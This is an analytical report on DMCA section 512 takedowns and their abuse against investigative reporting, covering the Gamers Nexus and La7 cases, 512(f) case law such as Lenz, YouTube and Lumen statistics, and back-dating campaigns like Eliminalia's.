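Section 512 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) of 1998 is a platform safe harbor. Without it, a website could owe a copyright owner up to $150,000 for each work its users uploaded illegally, if a court found the infringement wilful. Section 512 frees the site from paying damages if it meets certain conditions, which include closing the accounts of repeat infringers and promptly removing material when a copyright owner complains. The process has five steps:

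1. **Notice.** The complainant identifies the copyrighted work and the offending material, gives contact details, and states a good-faith belief that neither the owner nor the law authorises the use. The complainant doesn't need to have registered the copyright, although the owner of a US work must register before suing.
2. **Removal.** The platform must act "expeditiously". The law sets no deadline.
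3. **Message to the uploader.** The platform must promptly tell the uploader that it has removed the material.
4. **Counter-notice.** The uploader can reply, under penalty of perjury, that she believes in good faith the removal was a mistake. She must give her name, address and telephone number and consent to be sued in federal court.
5. **Restoration or lawsuit.** The platform restores the material after 10 to 14 business days, unless the complainant reports having sued the uploader.

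Responding to a takedown notice is voluntary, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 512 of Title 17*, but a platform that ignores one risks losing its immunity. The law professor Goldman (2026) points out in *Does 512(f) Apply Differently to Counternotices Compared to Takedown Notices?* that the law does not compel a platform to honour a counter-notice either. A platform that wrongly keeps a video offline risks little, because its terms of service usually leave the uploader with no claim worth pursuing.

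The complainant also takes less risk than the uploader. The complainant swears under penalty of perjury only that they have the owner's authority, not that the material infringes, while the uploader must swear that she believes the removal was wrong.

Counter-notices are especially hard for anonymous researchers. Suppose someone in Kuala Lumpur posts a video about a server reseller that includes 30 seconds of the reseller's own advertising. If the reseller complains and the platform removes the video, she has to give the company her home address to contest the removal. She also has to agree that she can be sued in a district where the platform can be found, which for YouTube means California. Even if she does nothing, the reseller can swear to use her name only to protect its copyright and ask a court clerk for a subpoena ordering the platform to identify her.

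Search engines have a safe harbor too, but the duty to tell the uploader about a takedown applies to platforms that host the material. Press Gazette's *US copyright law has been weaponised to silence reporting around the world* describes two articles that Google dropped from its search results after complaints. Google did not notify the trade magazine, which learned of the removals from search specialists following the story.

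### YouTube's own rules

YouTube accepts copyright takedown notices from anyone through a public webform and gives some copyright owners access to more powerful tools. YouTube's figures, reported by Tubefilter (2024), show that the rate of attempted abuse is about ten times higher through the webform than through those tools.

The DMCA requires a policy on repeat infringers but leaves the details to each platform. On YouTube, a channel normally gets a strike when the platform accepts a removal request against it, and the strike expires after 90 days. YouTube can terminate a channel that has three active strikes and remove all its videos, even if no court has found that the channel infringed anything. An impersonator's false complaints left Domtendo, a YouTuber who covers video games, one strike away from termination.

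The complainant can end a takedown faster than the uploader can. YouTube's *Retract a copyright removal request* explains that the complainant can withdraw a request by sending an email from the original address or company domain.

Content ID, YouTube's automated matching system, works outside the DMCA's procedure. Broadcasters and record companies upload reference copies of their work, and software compares them with other people's videos. When it finds a match, the copyright owner can block the video, collect its advertising income or just track its audience. A match normally doesn't bring a copyright strike. The uploader can dispute it, and the owner has 30 days to respond. If the video is blocked, the uploader can skip the dispute and appeal immediately, which cuts the owner's time to respond to seven days. But an uploader who appeals risks a strike, because the owner can reject the appeal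 and send a formal removal request.

### Abuse and its neighbours

Takedown abuse is sending a copyright notice to get material removed while knowing that the claim is unfounded, or not caring whether it is. *‘I terminated this channel’*, by the investigative journalism network OCCRP, describes a clear example. YouTube had removed the channel of the news outlet Monitori after copyright complaints. Monitori's reporter contacted the complainant, who confirmed that he had terminated the channel and offered to withdraw his complaints for $380 per video. YouTube later restored the channel.

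An honest mistake can have the same immediate effect as an abusive claim. Grant Sanderson, who makes mathematics videos as 3Blue1Brown, lost a Bitcoin explainer that was entirely his own work to a copyright claim. The company responsible apologised and retracted the claim, according to Indie Hackers' *A copyright strike nearly sank a famous YouTuber's channel*. When software matches a video to the wrong reference copy, the mistake may occur without anyone having considered whether the video infringes copyright.

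Abuse is hardest to distinguish from sincere but overbroad claims, in which the complainant owns a copyright but overestimates what it covers. The video-game publisher Take-Two may have made such claims when it tried to suppress leaks of Grand Theft Auto 6. Its notices also affected the retailer GameStop and a games journalist who had done nothing wrong, according to Techdirt's *Take-Two’s Leak Burying DMCA Attempts Snared GameStop & Gaming Journalist* (2026).

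An overreaching takedown request is abuse only if the complainant acted in bad faith, and the uploader usually can't tell whether they did. A ransom demand or a false identity proves bad faith, but a large company with a real copyright is unlikely to leave that kind of evidence.

### Bloomberg and the Gamers Nexus film

Gamers Nexus published its film about smuggled Nvidia chips on 17 August 2025. By 21 August YouTube had removed it after a complaint from Bloomberg. The complaint was over roughly 75 seconds of President Trump speaking about Nvidia's H20, a chip made for the Chinese market.

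Steve Burke, the channel's editor, called the claim unfounded. His lawyers sent Bloomberg a demand letter and the channel filed a counter-notice, according to a summary of its response video in a Mastodon thread started by the user xt. Burke also went to Bloomberg's New York offices with a camera. He said a security guard told him that Bloomberg's legal team had reviewed the claim by hand. Bloomberg's lawyers would not meet him and asked to deal only with his lawyers.

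Bloomberg's official reason for the takedown was unknown when Woznicki wrote about the dispute in *A video about the black market for Nvidia graphics cards*. The only account of its legal position is second-hand. A post in the AnandTech forum thread *Gamers Nexus investigating Chinese GPU black market* said Bloomberg argued that the channel should have licensed the footage.

#### Was the clip fair use?

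Fair use, which courts assess using four factors, lets people reuse copyrighted work without permission for purposes such as criticism and news reporting. Bloomberg did not own the president's words, but a broadcaster can own its recording of a speech. *Booed but Copyrighted*, by the law firm Reed Smith, makes the same distinction about crowds booing at an event. Someone may own the footage, but nobody owns the fact that the crowd booed.

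The film's purpose was journalism, and Burke talked over part of the clip to add technical context. The channel earns money from its videos, which counts slightly against it. Bloomberg could also argue that Burke only needed to quote Trump, not show him.

The nature of the work favours Gamers Nexus, because a recording of a public speech is factual and copyright law protects factual works less strongly than fiction or music.

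To judge how much was copied, the law compares the clip with the work it came from. Seventy-five seconds would be a small part of an hour-long broadcast but more than half of a two-minute news item. Gamers Nexus instead compared the clip with its own 209-minute film, pointing out that it made up about 0.5 percent of the running time.

Few people would watch a three-and-a-half-hour film about smuggling as a substitute for Bloomberg's coverage of the speech. But broadcasters sell licences for footage, and a court might count the lost fee as harm to Bloomberg's market.

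The first two fair use factors and most of the fourth favour Gamers Nexus, so its defence looks strong, though no court has ruled on it. Jordan Schneider, who hosts ChinaTalk, watched the whole film and wrote that it had "zero business getting struck".

#### How the film came back

Gamers Nexus' *YouTube's Systematic Punishment* reports that YouTube accepted the counter-notice and restored the film exactly ten business days later, the shortest wait the DMCA allows. The channel doesn't give the date, but if YouTube accepted the form around 21 August, the film came back in early September. It had been online for no more than four days before the takedown and was then offline for at least two weeks. Bloomberg evidently did not sue in time to stop the restoration.

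Woznicki reported that YouTube had admitted the strike was unjustified. That is probably an overstatement, since YouTube's acceptance of a counter-notice means only that the form meets the formal requirements.

Gamers Nexus said it had lost advertising income and momentum. A new video often gets much of its audience in its first days, and the wait for the film to be restored fell within its first three weeks. Viewers uploaded copies to their own channels in the meantime, so people who knew about the film could still find it. Gamers Nexus had about two and a half million subscribers who could tell others about the film, and few independent researchers have an audience that large.

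#### Was it abuse?

Burke suggested, in what he labelled speculation, that Bloomberg may have been motivated by its competing video about Chinese data centres, its sponsored content for Nvidia or its business in China. In *The NVIDIA AI GPU Black Market* (2025), a written version of the film, Gamers Nexus referred to "what we felt was censorship".

Bloomberg's journalists later challenged the figures that Nvidia had given the US government about Megaspeed, which suggests that Bloomberg's complaint was not meant to protect Nvidia. This is weak evidence, because the lawyers who police Bloomberg's footage may not consult its reporters. A simpler explanation is that Bloomberg sells news footage and complained because someone used it without paying.

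Bloomberg knew that journalists can rely on fair use. In 2014 it won a court ruling that it could publish a confidential phone call in full, according to *A Critic Uses the DMCA to Avoid Criticism* by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. But its lawyers could accept that principle and still believe that Gamers Nexus needed a licence. Bloomberg's failure to sue does not prove bad faith either, since a lawsuit would have cost far more than 75 seconds of footage was worth.

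If the security guard was right about the manual review, the claim did not result from an automated mismatch. It was probably overbroad, but no public evidence shows that Bloomberg knew it was unfounded or did not care whether it was, so abuse remains unproven.

### La7 and Nvidia's own trailer

In 2026 YouTube blocked the trailer for DLSS 5, Nvidia's software for improving video-game graphics, on Nvidia's official channel. The block came about a month after the product's announcement, according to Insider Gaming's *NVIDIA’s Own DLSS 5 Video Taken Down by a Copyright Claim*. La7, an Italian television channel, had used the footage in its own coverage. People who tried to watch the trailer saw a message that it contained content from La7, which had blocked it in their country. Velasco reproduces the message in *YouTube’s Copyright System Is So Bad*.

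Accounts of the cause differ. The technology site Notebookcheck thought Content ID was responsible. Broadcasters routinely upload their programmes to it as reference copies, so the software could have matched the trailer with La7's news report and treated the report as the original. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's own DLSS 5 announcement video gets taken down by YouTube* suggested instead that an overzealous La7 employee had sent a mass DMCA complaint, which YouTube's systems then applied to every video with the same footage.

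The on-screen message supports Notebookcheck's account. YouTube uses that wording for Content ID claims that block a video in certain countries, while a DMCA removal normally takes a video down everywhere. If this was a Content ID claim, reports of a "strike" were probably wrong.

If Notebookcheck is right, this was an automated mismatch, and La7's error was to upload a programme that included other people's footage. If an employee instead sent a mass complaint without checking who owned the trailer, the case is closer to abuse, because the employee may not have cared whether the claim was true. No evidence suggests that La7 wanted to hide the trailer, which it had just shown to its viewers.

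Nvidia's video was restored, but Tom's Hardware reported that creators who had used the same clip in their own videos were also affected and would probably find it harder to recover theirs. An investigator whose film included a few seconds of an Nvidia presentation could face the same problem if a broadcaster had shown those seconds first. The DMCA's penalty for false claims might not help her, because it covers misrepresentations made under section 512, and Content ID claims are made under YouTube's own rules.

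### Why false notices rarely cost the sender anything

Under Section 512(f), anyone who "knowingly materially misrepresents" that material infringes is liable for the damage, including the victim's legal fees. Uploaders rarely win these claims, mainly because they have to prove what the sender of the takedown notice believed.

#### The Lenz test

In 2007 Stephanie Lenz posted a 29-second video of her toddler dancing to a Prince song. Universal Music had YouTube remove it, and Lenz sued. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, held in 2015 that a copyright owner must consider fair use before sending a notice and can be liable for failing to do so. Davis Wright Tremaine's *The Dancing Baby Grooves to Mixed Victory* (2015), a law firm's analysis, explains that the owner needs only a "subjective good-faith belief" that the use infringes, so an owner who considers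 fair use but misjudges it is usually not liable.

According to a summary attached to the Ninth Circuit's opinion in *Lenz v. Universal Music* (2015), a victim can recover nominal damages, so someone without a financial loss can still sue, though the award may be tiny. Lenz and Universal settled in 2018, eleven years after Lenz's video came down.

Judge Milan Smith dissented in part from the Ninth Circuit's amended opinion in *Lenz v. Universal Music Corp*. In his view, a sender who knows that it doesn't know whether a claim is true should count as making a knowing misrepresentation. This reading would bring the law closer to the ordinary idea of abuse, which includes not caring whether a claim is true. Under the majority's test, a careless but sincere sender escapes liability.

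Other courts have mostly followed the same approach. A judge in the Southern District of New York applied the subjective test in 2025. Loeb & Loeb's *Mishiyev v. UMG Recordings, Inc* (2024) describes a court that treated a failure to consider fair use as a misrepresentation but accepted a good-faith belief as a complete defence.

#### Fifteen videos from Waltham

A ruling from August 2026 shows how little the sender of a takedown notice has to do. Channel 781 is a group of volunteer journalists in Waltham, Massachusetts, who post short clips of city government meetings. In September 2023 the local public-access station, WCAC, which records the meetings, sent YouTube three takedown notices covering 15 of the group's videos. YouTube removed the videos and disabled the channel days before a local election. It restored the videos two months later, after EFF intervened.

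EFF then represented the group in a lawsuit against WCAC. The station's employee had read about fair use, watched a short YouTube video about it, and decided that some clips might qualify and others did not. He had overlooked relevant facts, including how little footage the journalists used. There was also evidence that the station disliked the political use of its recordings. The judge still found a subjective good-faith belief, and held that the law does not require "a perfect or even reasonable fair use analysis". EFF plans to appeal, according to its *Court Rules Against Citizen Journalists in DMCA Takedown Case* (2026), which is not a neutral source because EFF is the group's counsel.

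In *A 512(f) Case Survived a Motion to Dismiss. Guess What Happened Next*, Goldman imagines a sender who testifies that he considered fair use and decided it probably didn't apply. Goldman sees no obvious way for the uploader to win after that. One argument for the judge's test is that a stricter rule would punish some copyright owners for reasonable errors, since they face huge numbers of infringing copies and fair use is hard to predict even for lawyers.

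#### The few successes

The early case most like a chip investigation is *Online Policy Group v. Diebold* (2004). Students had published internal emails in which staff at Diebold, a voting machine maker, discussed flaws in its equipment. Diebold sent takedown notices to internet providers. A federal court in California ruled that no reasonable copyright owner could have thought copyright protected the emails about technical problems, and Diebold agreed to pay $125,000. But under the judge's test, senders were also liable if they should have known their claims were false. Two months later, in *Rossi v. Motion Picture Association of America*, the Ninth Circuit instead adopted the subjective test, which depends on what the sender actually believed. An investigator who published a reseller's leaked emails today would therefore find it harder to win a case over the reseller's takedown notices.

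Later successful claims over abusive takedowns often involve an opponent who has no copyright in the material or never appears in court. In *Automattic v. Steiner*, student journalist Oliver Hotham had quoted a press statement that the group Straight Pride UK had sent him. According to the law firm Finnegan, the group used a DMCA notice to have his article removed. Hotham sued with Automattic, the company that runs WordPress.com. The man behind the notice did not defend the case, and the court awarded $25,084, including $22,264 in legal fees and $960 for Hotham's time. A judgment against a person abroad is hard to collect.

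*It Takes a Lot for 512(f) Claims to Survive* (Goldman, 2026) describes a 2024 Michigan case in which the court found a knowing misrepresentation because the senders owned no copyright in any of the posts they had complained about. Records can settle who owns a copyright, but a sender's belief about fair use is much harder to disprove. A smuggler who objects to the use of his own promotional video is therefore safer than one who invents a copyright.

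Direct evidence of what a sender was thinking is rare. In January 2026, one claim about counter-notices, which section 512(f) also covers, survived an early challenge. According to the complaint, a defendant had posted a video about "100% safe fair use", ignored his own advice and demanded $9,000 from the copyright owner. Goldman expects few other cases to have facts like these.

#### What proof costs

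Suing over takedown notices and losing can be expensive. One failed plaintiff had to pay the other side $91,000, according to Goldman's list of cases. Goldman's *Copyright Takedown Notices May Be Affecting Your Washing Machine Options* describes another plaintiff, who added a state-law claim over the same notices and owed $27,000 when the court dismissed that claim. The court relied on California's anti-SLAPP law, which protects people against lawsuits over their speech and in that case protected the sender of the takedown notices.

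Gamers Nexus would face the same difficulties if it sued Bloomberg. It would need evidence of what Bloomberg's lawyers believed when they reviewed the clip, and attorney-client privilege would protect much of their correspondence unless Bloomberg chose to rely on it. Bloomberg might need only one witness to testify that the company considered fair use and thought the channel needed a licence. The loss the channel could most easily prove would be at least two weeks of advertising income from one film.

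## How common abusive takedowns are

Bloomberg's complaint about the Gamers Nexus film was one of millions of copyright complaints that YouTube received in 2025. Published figures for the share of such complaints that are wrong range from under 1 percent to 70 percent, mostly because they measure different things.

### Four rates

| Rate | What it counts | Out of |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate | Notices that are wrong in law or fact, whatever the sender believed | All notices |
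| Abuse rate | Notices whose sender knew the claim was unfounded, or did not care | All notices |
| Dispute rate | Removals or claims that the uploader formally contests | All removals or claims |
| Reversal rate | Disputes that the uploader wins | All disputes |

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a platform receives 1,000 takedown notices and grants them all. Of these, 100 are wrong, including 20 whose senders knew they were wrong or did not care. Uploaders contest 10 removals and win 6. The error rate is 10 percent, the abuse rate 2 percent, the dispute rate 1 percent, and the reversal rate among disputed removals 60 percent. The platform could truthfully report that 99 percent of its removals went uncontested, even though 10 percent were wrong.

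Some companies publish an acceptance rate instead, meaning the share of requests they grant. In the first half of 2026, Microsoft accepted 99.71 percent of the 254.7 million web addresses that copyright owners asked it to drop from Bing, not counting requests it threw out at a preliminary stage. Reddit rejected 30 percent of its 66,221 notices in the same months, according to VPNLab.io's *Reddit removed 19% more content over copyright in H1* (2026). The gap could reflect differences in the senders, the material or the care each company takes. A company that checked nothing would accept everything, so a high acceptance rate is not evidence of accuracy.

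### Reading the notices by hand

Estimating the error rate of takedown notices requires people to read them. For *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice*, Urban, Karaganis and Schofield (2016) had graduate law students read by hand a random sample from more than 108 million requests in the archive of Lumen, a Harvard project that collects takedown notices. Most of the requests asked Google to remove pages from its web search. Karaganis and Urban (2015) report in *The rise of the robo notice* that the sample was 1,800 requests from six months of 2013.

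Nearly 30 percent of the sampled requests were questionable. One in 25 targeted material that did not match the work the sender claimed to own, which scales up to about 4.5 million requests in the full set. The margin of error on that share is about one percentage point for a random sample of 1,800, so the true number was probably between 3.5 and 5.5 million. Another 15 percent of requests may not have identified the work or the copy clearly enough. One in 14 raised a fair use question, and some senders were still reporting websites that had shut down.

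The "questionable" category is broad. It includes notices that describe a pirated film badly, even though the film may well be pirated. About 4 percent of the requests were mismatches, and 30 percent were doubtful in some way. Neither figure measures abuse, because all the requests appeared to come from automated systems and a student reading a form can't tell what the sender knew. More than two-thirds of the requests concerned torrent or file search sites, which have little in common with a newspaper.

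Individuals and small businesses sent most of the takedown requests to Google's image search, and 70 percent of the requests raised serious questions about their validity. But one person sent 53 percent of the sample, and all of that person's requests were probably invalid. Among the remaining requests, about 36 percent were questionable.

The 2013 data cover only notices that recipients, mainly Google, chose to share with Lumen. Google also helped pay for the coding and, as a recipient of notices, benefits from a finding that senders make mistakes, although Urban and colleagues say that no funder reviewed the results. The volume has since grown enormously. In *Google’s Frozen DMCA Report Misses 3.4 Billion URLs, Raw Data Shows*, Van der Sar calculated from the company's bulk data that copyright owners reported 5.25 billion web addresses to Google Search between January and 28 November 2026.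 If 4 percent were still mismatches, 210 million addresses would have been reported in error, but nobody has checked whether the old share still applies.

### YouTube's own figures

YouTube's Copyright Transparency Report is unusual in giving an abuse rate. YouTube counts a takedown request as abusive when its reviewers reject it as a likely false and malicious claim of ownership. This is narrower than the ordinary meaning because it leaves out false requests that fooled the reviewers and complaints from real copyright owners who know that fair use protects the video.

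In 2025 reviewers classed more than 6 percent of requests through YouTube's public webform as abusive, according to TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.5 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2025*. That is roughly 188,000 abusive requests, or more than 500 a day, if the removal rate was the same as in the second half of 2023, when 86.3 percent of webform requests ended in removal. Uploaders contested 9.9 percent of webform removals in 2025, a little over 267,000, so there were about 2.7 million removals and, at the 2023 rate, about 3.1 million requests.

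The last half of 2023, for which YouTube published exact counts, gives almost the same pace.

| Tool | Who may use it | Requests, July to December 2023 | Abusive | Invalid for other reasons | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Webform | Anyone with an account | 1,527,846 | 6.17% (about 94,000) | 6.48% | 86.30% |
| Copyright Match Tool | Channels in YouTube's partner programme and people who have sent a valid notice before | 2,222,304 | 0.96% (about 21,000) | 4.04% | 94.93% |
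| Enterprise Webform | About 8,500 users | 3,390,191 | 0.00% | 1.34% | 98.60% |

TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processes 4 Million Content ID Claims Per Day, Transparency Report Reveals* gives the webform's abuse rate as 8.6 percent in the first half of 2021, so the rate has fallen since then. But these figures cover only the attempts that YouTube stopped. Fake complaints that succeed, like those that took down the Georgian outlet Monitori's channel in 2026, look like ordinary removals in the statistics. If reviewers catch nine in ten abusive requests, the 188,000 they caught imply that about 21,000 more succeeded, and if they catch half, another 188,000 did. YouTube has not published an estimate of its catch rate.

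One small category of takedown requests comes closer to the chip investigator's problem. YouTube sometimes asks a complainant to confirm that they considered fair use or a similar exception, and leaves the video up if the answer is inadequate. This happened to 0.42 percent of webform requests, or about 6,400 in six months. YouTube gives the example of a company that tried to remove a video criticising it with excerpts from the company's own commercial.

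The counter-notices are a poor guide to how many removals were wrong. In the 2023 data, YouTube forwarded only 21.4 percent of them to the complainant and rejected 75.8 percent. Some of the rejected uploaders had misunderstood the law, for instance by arguing that they had credited the owner. Others had left out a required detail such as their address. A researcher who withheld their address to stay anonymous would be in this second group, even with an excellent fair use defence.

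#### Content ID disputes

Content ID, YouTube's automated matching system, handled 2,502,941,368 claims in 2025, more than 99 percent of all copyright actions on the platform. Uploaders disputed 12,840,608 of them (0.51 percent) and won 67.42 percent of those disputes, or about 8.7 million.

Disputes alone can't establish the true error rate. It was 0.35 percent if every undisputed claim was correct. If undisputed claims were wrong as often as disputed ones, nearly 1.7 billion claims were wrong, which is implausible. The true rate lies somewhere between. Owners choose to collect advertising income on more than 90 percent of claims, so the video usually stays up, and many uploaders may not care who earns the money. Objecting to YouTube's first report in 2021, EFF said users lack the time and money to press for something better.

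An uploader's win doesn't prove that the claim was wrong either. Uploaders win when the claimant drops the claim or fails to answer within 30 days, and an owner with thousands of disputes may not get to all of them. A failed dispute is even weaker evidence that the claim was valid, because the claimant decides it. In the 2023 data, about 94 percent of uploaders who lost a dispute gave up. Uploaders who appealed a claim in 2025 won 75 percent of the time, though people with strong cases are more likely to appeal.

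In 2024, uploaders disputed 1.13 percent of copyright claims made by hand and 0.54 percent of automated ones, according to TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.2 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2024*. But an automated error can affect many more channels. A news channel once uploaded a broadcast that included NASA's public-domain footage of a Mars rover, and Content ID then made claims against every other channel that had used the footage, including NASA's.

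### Campaigns against news articles

Lumen's researchers look for fraud directly, so they can count false notices but not give a rate. Their best-known work concerns back-dated copies. The sender copies a news article onto another website, gives the copy an earlier date, and tells Google that the real article infringes it. The sender then deletes the copy so that the text disappears. Lumen says this scam has spread since 2013, and its early pilot covered 42 notices aimed at 52 web addresses.

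In 2022 Shreya Tewari, a research fellow at Lumen, found nearly 34,000 takedown notices that relied on back-dated copies of articles. Techdirt's *Copyright As Censorship* (2022) reports that all of them came from 30 senders and targeted 550 domains, mostly online news sites. The articles generally alleged corruption, sexual harassment or other misconduct by the same set of people. The count includes notices whether or not Google removed the article, and it leaves out false notices that used other methods. Checking the copies against an archive that recorded when each page first appeared would expose many of them.

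A writer using the name Mike Burgersburg, who criticised cryptocurrencies on Substack, lost his entire blog to an abusive takedown. Masson, writing for a Canadian law school's blog, describes how a site called UNFT News copied Burgersburg's articles and changed the dates.

Single campaigns have since exceeded Tewari's whole collection. Lumen's *Takedowns* found almost 60,000 requests targeting articles about one Russian Olympian, all using one of the same nine descriptions, which first appeared on 14 February 2024. Senders can file several requests against the same page, so the number of articles may be much smaller. In another case, Lumen's *A Russian oligarch is still trying to erase himself from the internet* counted 4,075 notices that relied on a single domain, newsy24.net. Lumen infers the beneficiary from the articles' subject, which is reasonable but does not establish who paid.

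#### The Eliminalia files

In February 2023, Forbidden Stories, a network of journalists that continues the work of threatened reporters, published findings from almost 50,000 leaked internal documents from Eliminalia, a Spanish reputation firm. Eliminalia advertised that it removed "unwanted and erroneous information". The documents listed roughly 1,500 clients, and the journalists reported that these included scammers, spyware companies and convicted criminals, as described in Lumen's *What’s Behind The Unusual DMCA Notices From “Crowdstrike”?*.

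Rueckert (2023) describes the case of Daniel Sánchez, a reporter at a small Mexican outlet. From August 2018 he received weekly calls and messages from people who claimed to be lawyers and wanted him to take down an article. *Dark Ops Undercovered*, a technical analysis by the Swedish digital security organisation Qurium, found that Eliminalia had registered false ownership of articles with Safe Creative, a copyright registry, before filing copyright complaints. In 2020 someone copied a 2017 investigation by the Chilean outlet CIPER onto a fake news domain and back-dated the copy. The investigation was about land that banana producers had allegedly taken in Colombia.

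The files cover one company and end before the leak, so they can't be used to estimate Eliminalia's market share. They do show that people paid to have accurate reporting removed, which a transparency report cannot show.

#### Cases since 2023

In November 2023, Google sued in a California federal court over mass false takedown notices. Its complaint alleged that two men in Vietnam had opened at least 65 accounts and sent notices against more than 117,000 web addresses, mainly to push competitors' shops out of search results. At 2026 volumes, that would be about one in every 45,000 reported addresses. The suit doesn't seem to have discouraged others. Search Engine Roundtable, a trade site, wrote in 2026 that the problem had only grown since, but it based this on the complaints its editor sees, not on a count.

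Abusive takedowns are cheap enough for small companies to buy. Press Gazette found dozens of sellers on the freelance marketplace Fiverr offering takedowns from about €20 a request. It also reported that one entity, DRF Corporation, had filed more than 10,000 requests with Google. The man who claimed to have terminated Monitori's channel told OCCRP that his agency charged $3,000 to $5,000. A smuggler could afford either price to protect a shipment of servers worth millions.

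In 2024, the Peruvian news outlet Ojo Público received a copyright complaint over an article about a politician's alleged money laundering. Qurium's *The “Delete Negative Links” Industry* alleges that an Indian firm, Initiatrix Technologies, was behind the complaint and used fake identities and back-dated material. The Sun Sentinel newspaper found that more than 100 articles mentioning a Florida congressional candidate or his race vanished from Google's results within three weeks in 2026, according to Washington Examiner's *Forget smear campaigns. Politicians now use copyright law to scrub the truth*. The copyright complaints came from obscure British companies, and the candidate's campaign denied any involvement.

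Some false notices are sent in bulk without targeting anyone. Automattic's *Transparency Report Update* (2026) says that Automattic, which owns WordPress.com, received 838 reports it could not act on from a monitoring company called Enforcity in the second half of 2025. Many were AI-generated notices about pages that did not exist. Automattic suspects that such companies earn money for each report, whether or not it is valid. These notices would raise a measured abuse rate and use up reviewers' time without silencing anyone.

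The clearest evidence of successful abuse has come from outside pressure. After the Wall Street Journal asked about suspicious removals in 2020, Google restored more than 52,000 links it decided it had wrongly removed. Forged court orders are a related problem. The law professor Eugene Volokh examined 700 orders sent to Google and found nearly 200 highly suspect, of which he confirmed 80 as forgeries, according to Harvard Law School.

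### Planted notices and silent uploaders

The main difficulty in studying real takedown notices is telling which ones are false. Experimenters can avoid it by sending notices they know to be false. In 2004 Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital rights group, posted a text by the nineteenth-century writer Multatuli, long out of copyright, on accounts at ten Dutch hosting companies. The group then used a free email address to complain in the name of an invented society that claimed to own the text. Seven companies removed it, and one also gave the complainant the customer's personal details.

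With only ten companies tested, a result of seven is compatible with a true share of companies that would comply anywhere from 35 to 93 percent. Dutch law also did not prescribe a form like the DMCA's. In a similar test at about the same time, Oxford researchers sent a British and an American provider copyright complaints about a chapter of John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty*. The British provider took it down, while the American one first asked for the sworn statement that the DMCA requires. Formal requirements may therefore stop careless false complaints, but people who back-date articles fill in the form. Anyone repeating the experiment in the United States today would be knowingly sending false notices and could be liable under section 512(f).

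Lenka Fiala and Martin Husovec used a laboratory experiment to study why platforms remove too much and creators object too little. In the experiment, as in practice, a platform risks a penalty for leaving up illegal material and loses little by deleting lawful material. Creators who expect the platform to ignore them see no point in complaining, which gives the platform even less reason to avoid wrongful deletions. When the researchers added an independent body to settle disputes, with the platform paying if the creator won, more creators complained and platforms deleted less lawful material. The obstacles are probably larger outside the laboratory, where objecting can require creators to give a hostile company their home address.

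In a study published in 2019, the law professor Jonathon Penney surveyed American internet users about how they would react to a copyright notice. Many said it would make them more careful about what they posted, including material they had every right to post. People do not always predict their own behaviour well, and a professional investigator may be harder to deter than the average user. But Penney's finding is consistent with research by Urban and colleagues, who interviewed or surveyed nearly three dozen platforms and notice senders. The platforms generally described counter-notices as impractical and rare.

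A low dispute rate could result from an accurate system or from one that discourages objections. An investigator who decides not to publish a second film leaves no record of that decision.

### One notice against one investigation

Suppose a chip reseller sends YouTube one false notice about an investigation. If reviewers catch it, the abuse rate across 3.1 million requests rises by 0.00003 percentage points. If they miss it, YouTube records an ordinary removal and the abuse rate falls very slightly.

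If YouTube hosted 100 investigations of chip smuggling and false notices removed them all, viewers would find nothing on the subject. Yet those notices would make up 0.003 percent of the year's requests, too few to change the rounded abuse rate.

The rate of abusive takedowns can also change when the amount of abuse does not. Link-Busters, a company that sends notices for book publishers, reported about 280 million web addresses a month to Google until October 2026, when it reported 94 million. Mostly because of this drop, the total from all senders fell from 551 million in September to 394 million in October. If the number of false notices against news articles had stayed the same, their share of the total would have risen by 40 percent.

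Targeted suppression is best measured as a share of investigations or journalists. Press Gazette cites a claim that bogus copyright complaints have targeted a third of journalists who work in the global south or in exile. The claim comes from research that the media scholar Courtney Radsch cited in a report. It is weak evidence without details of the sample and the questions asked. Journalists who have received a false notice are more likely to answer a survey about them, which would push the figure up.

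### Counting notices against chip reporting

No dataset counts takedown notices against reporting on AI chips. The Gamers Nexus film is the one well-documented removal, and nobody has shown that Bloomberg acted in bad faith. One known case isn't enough to estimate a rate. The absence of other known cases is only weak evidence that abusive takedowns are rare, because Google doesn't always tell a publisher that it has removed an article from search results.

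A researcher could count abusive takedowns fairly cheaply. She would first list published investigations, including those from small channels and non-English outlets, whether or not anyone had complained about them, because starting from known takedowns would inflate the rate. She would then search Lumen for each article's address and ask each publisher about removals on YouTube, Facebook and other platforms, since Meta, unlike Google, does not publish the complaints it receives. For every notice she would record the sender, the work claimed, the days offline and the outcome. Two people could then separately judge each notice as correct, mistaken, abusive or unclear.

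She would also need a comparison group, such as product reviews from the same outlets, because any video that borrows news footage attracts complaints. Her estimate would still be imprecise. If she found no false notices against 100 investigations, the true rate could be as high as 3 percent, and if she found one, it could be anywhere from almost zero to about 5 percent.

Access to the records could be a problem for a larger study. Google's public copyright page has shown no new data since early May 2026, although the bulk file that Van der Sar used still updates and includes totals by domain. Contributions to Lumen are voluntary in the United States. In February 2026, Lumen declined to give a journalist automated access for a study of one prolific sender, saying the project was "not aligned" with its mission, according to the journalist's account in Hacking But Legal, *Lumen's Quiet Veto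 on DMCA Abuse Investigations*. A list of 100 investigations is short enough to search by hand.

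## Platform rules, account suspensions and loss of data access

Platforms remove material for breaking their own rules far more often than in response to legal complaints like Bloomberg's about the Gamers Nexus film. In the first half of 2025, YouTube received about 742,000 legal notices from people and organisations in the EU, more than half of them about copyright, and took 52.6 million actions on its own initiative, according to Google's *EU Digital Services Act (EU DSA) Biannual VLOSE/VLOP Transparency Report* (2025). Google's own-initiative figure includes removals of videos that other users reported. A smuggler who owns no copyright in a film can therefore still try to get it removed by reporting it.

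An investigator can also lose access to the data she works with while everything she has published stays online. If a satellite company withholds images or a foreign registry blocks visitors from abroad, for example, appealing to a platform would not help her.

### Rules that could catch a chip investigation

Invoices, server logs and customs records often name people, and most large platforms forbid users to post home addresses or identity numbers without consent. In September 2024 X suspended the journalist Ken Klippenstein after he linked to a file that Iranian hackers had allegedly stolen on JD Vance, then a candidate for vice-president. X said the file showed Vance's addresses and most of his Social Security number. It restored the account the following month. Blacking out those details would probably have prevented the suspension, and chip investigators can black out personal details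 in an invoice before posting it.

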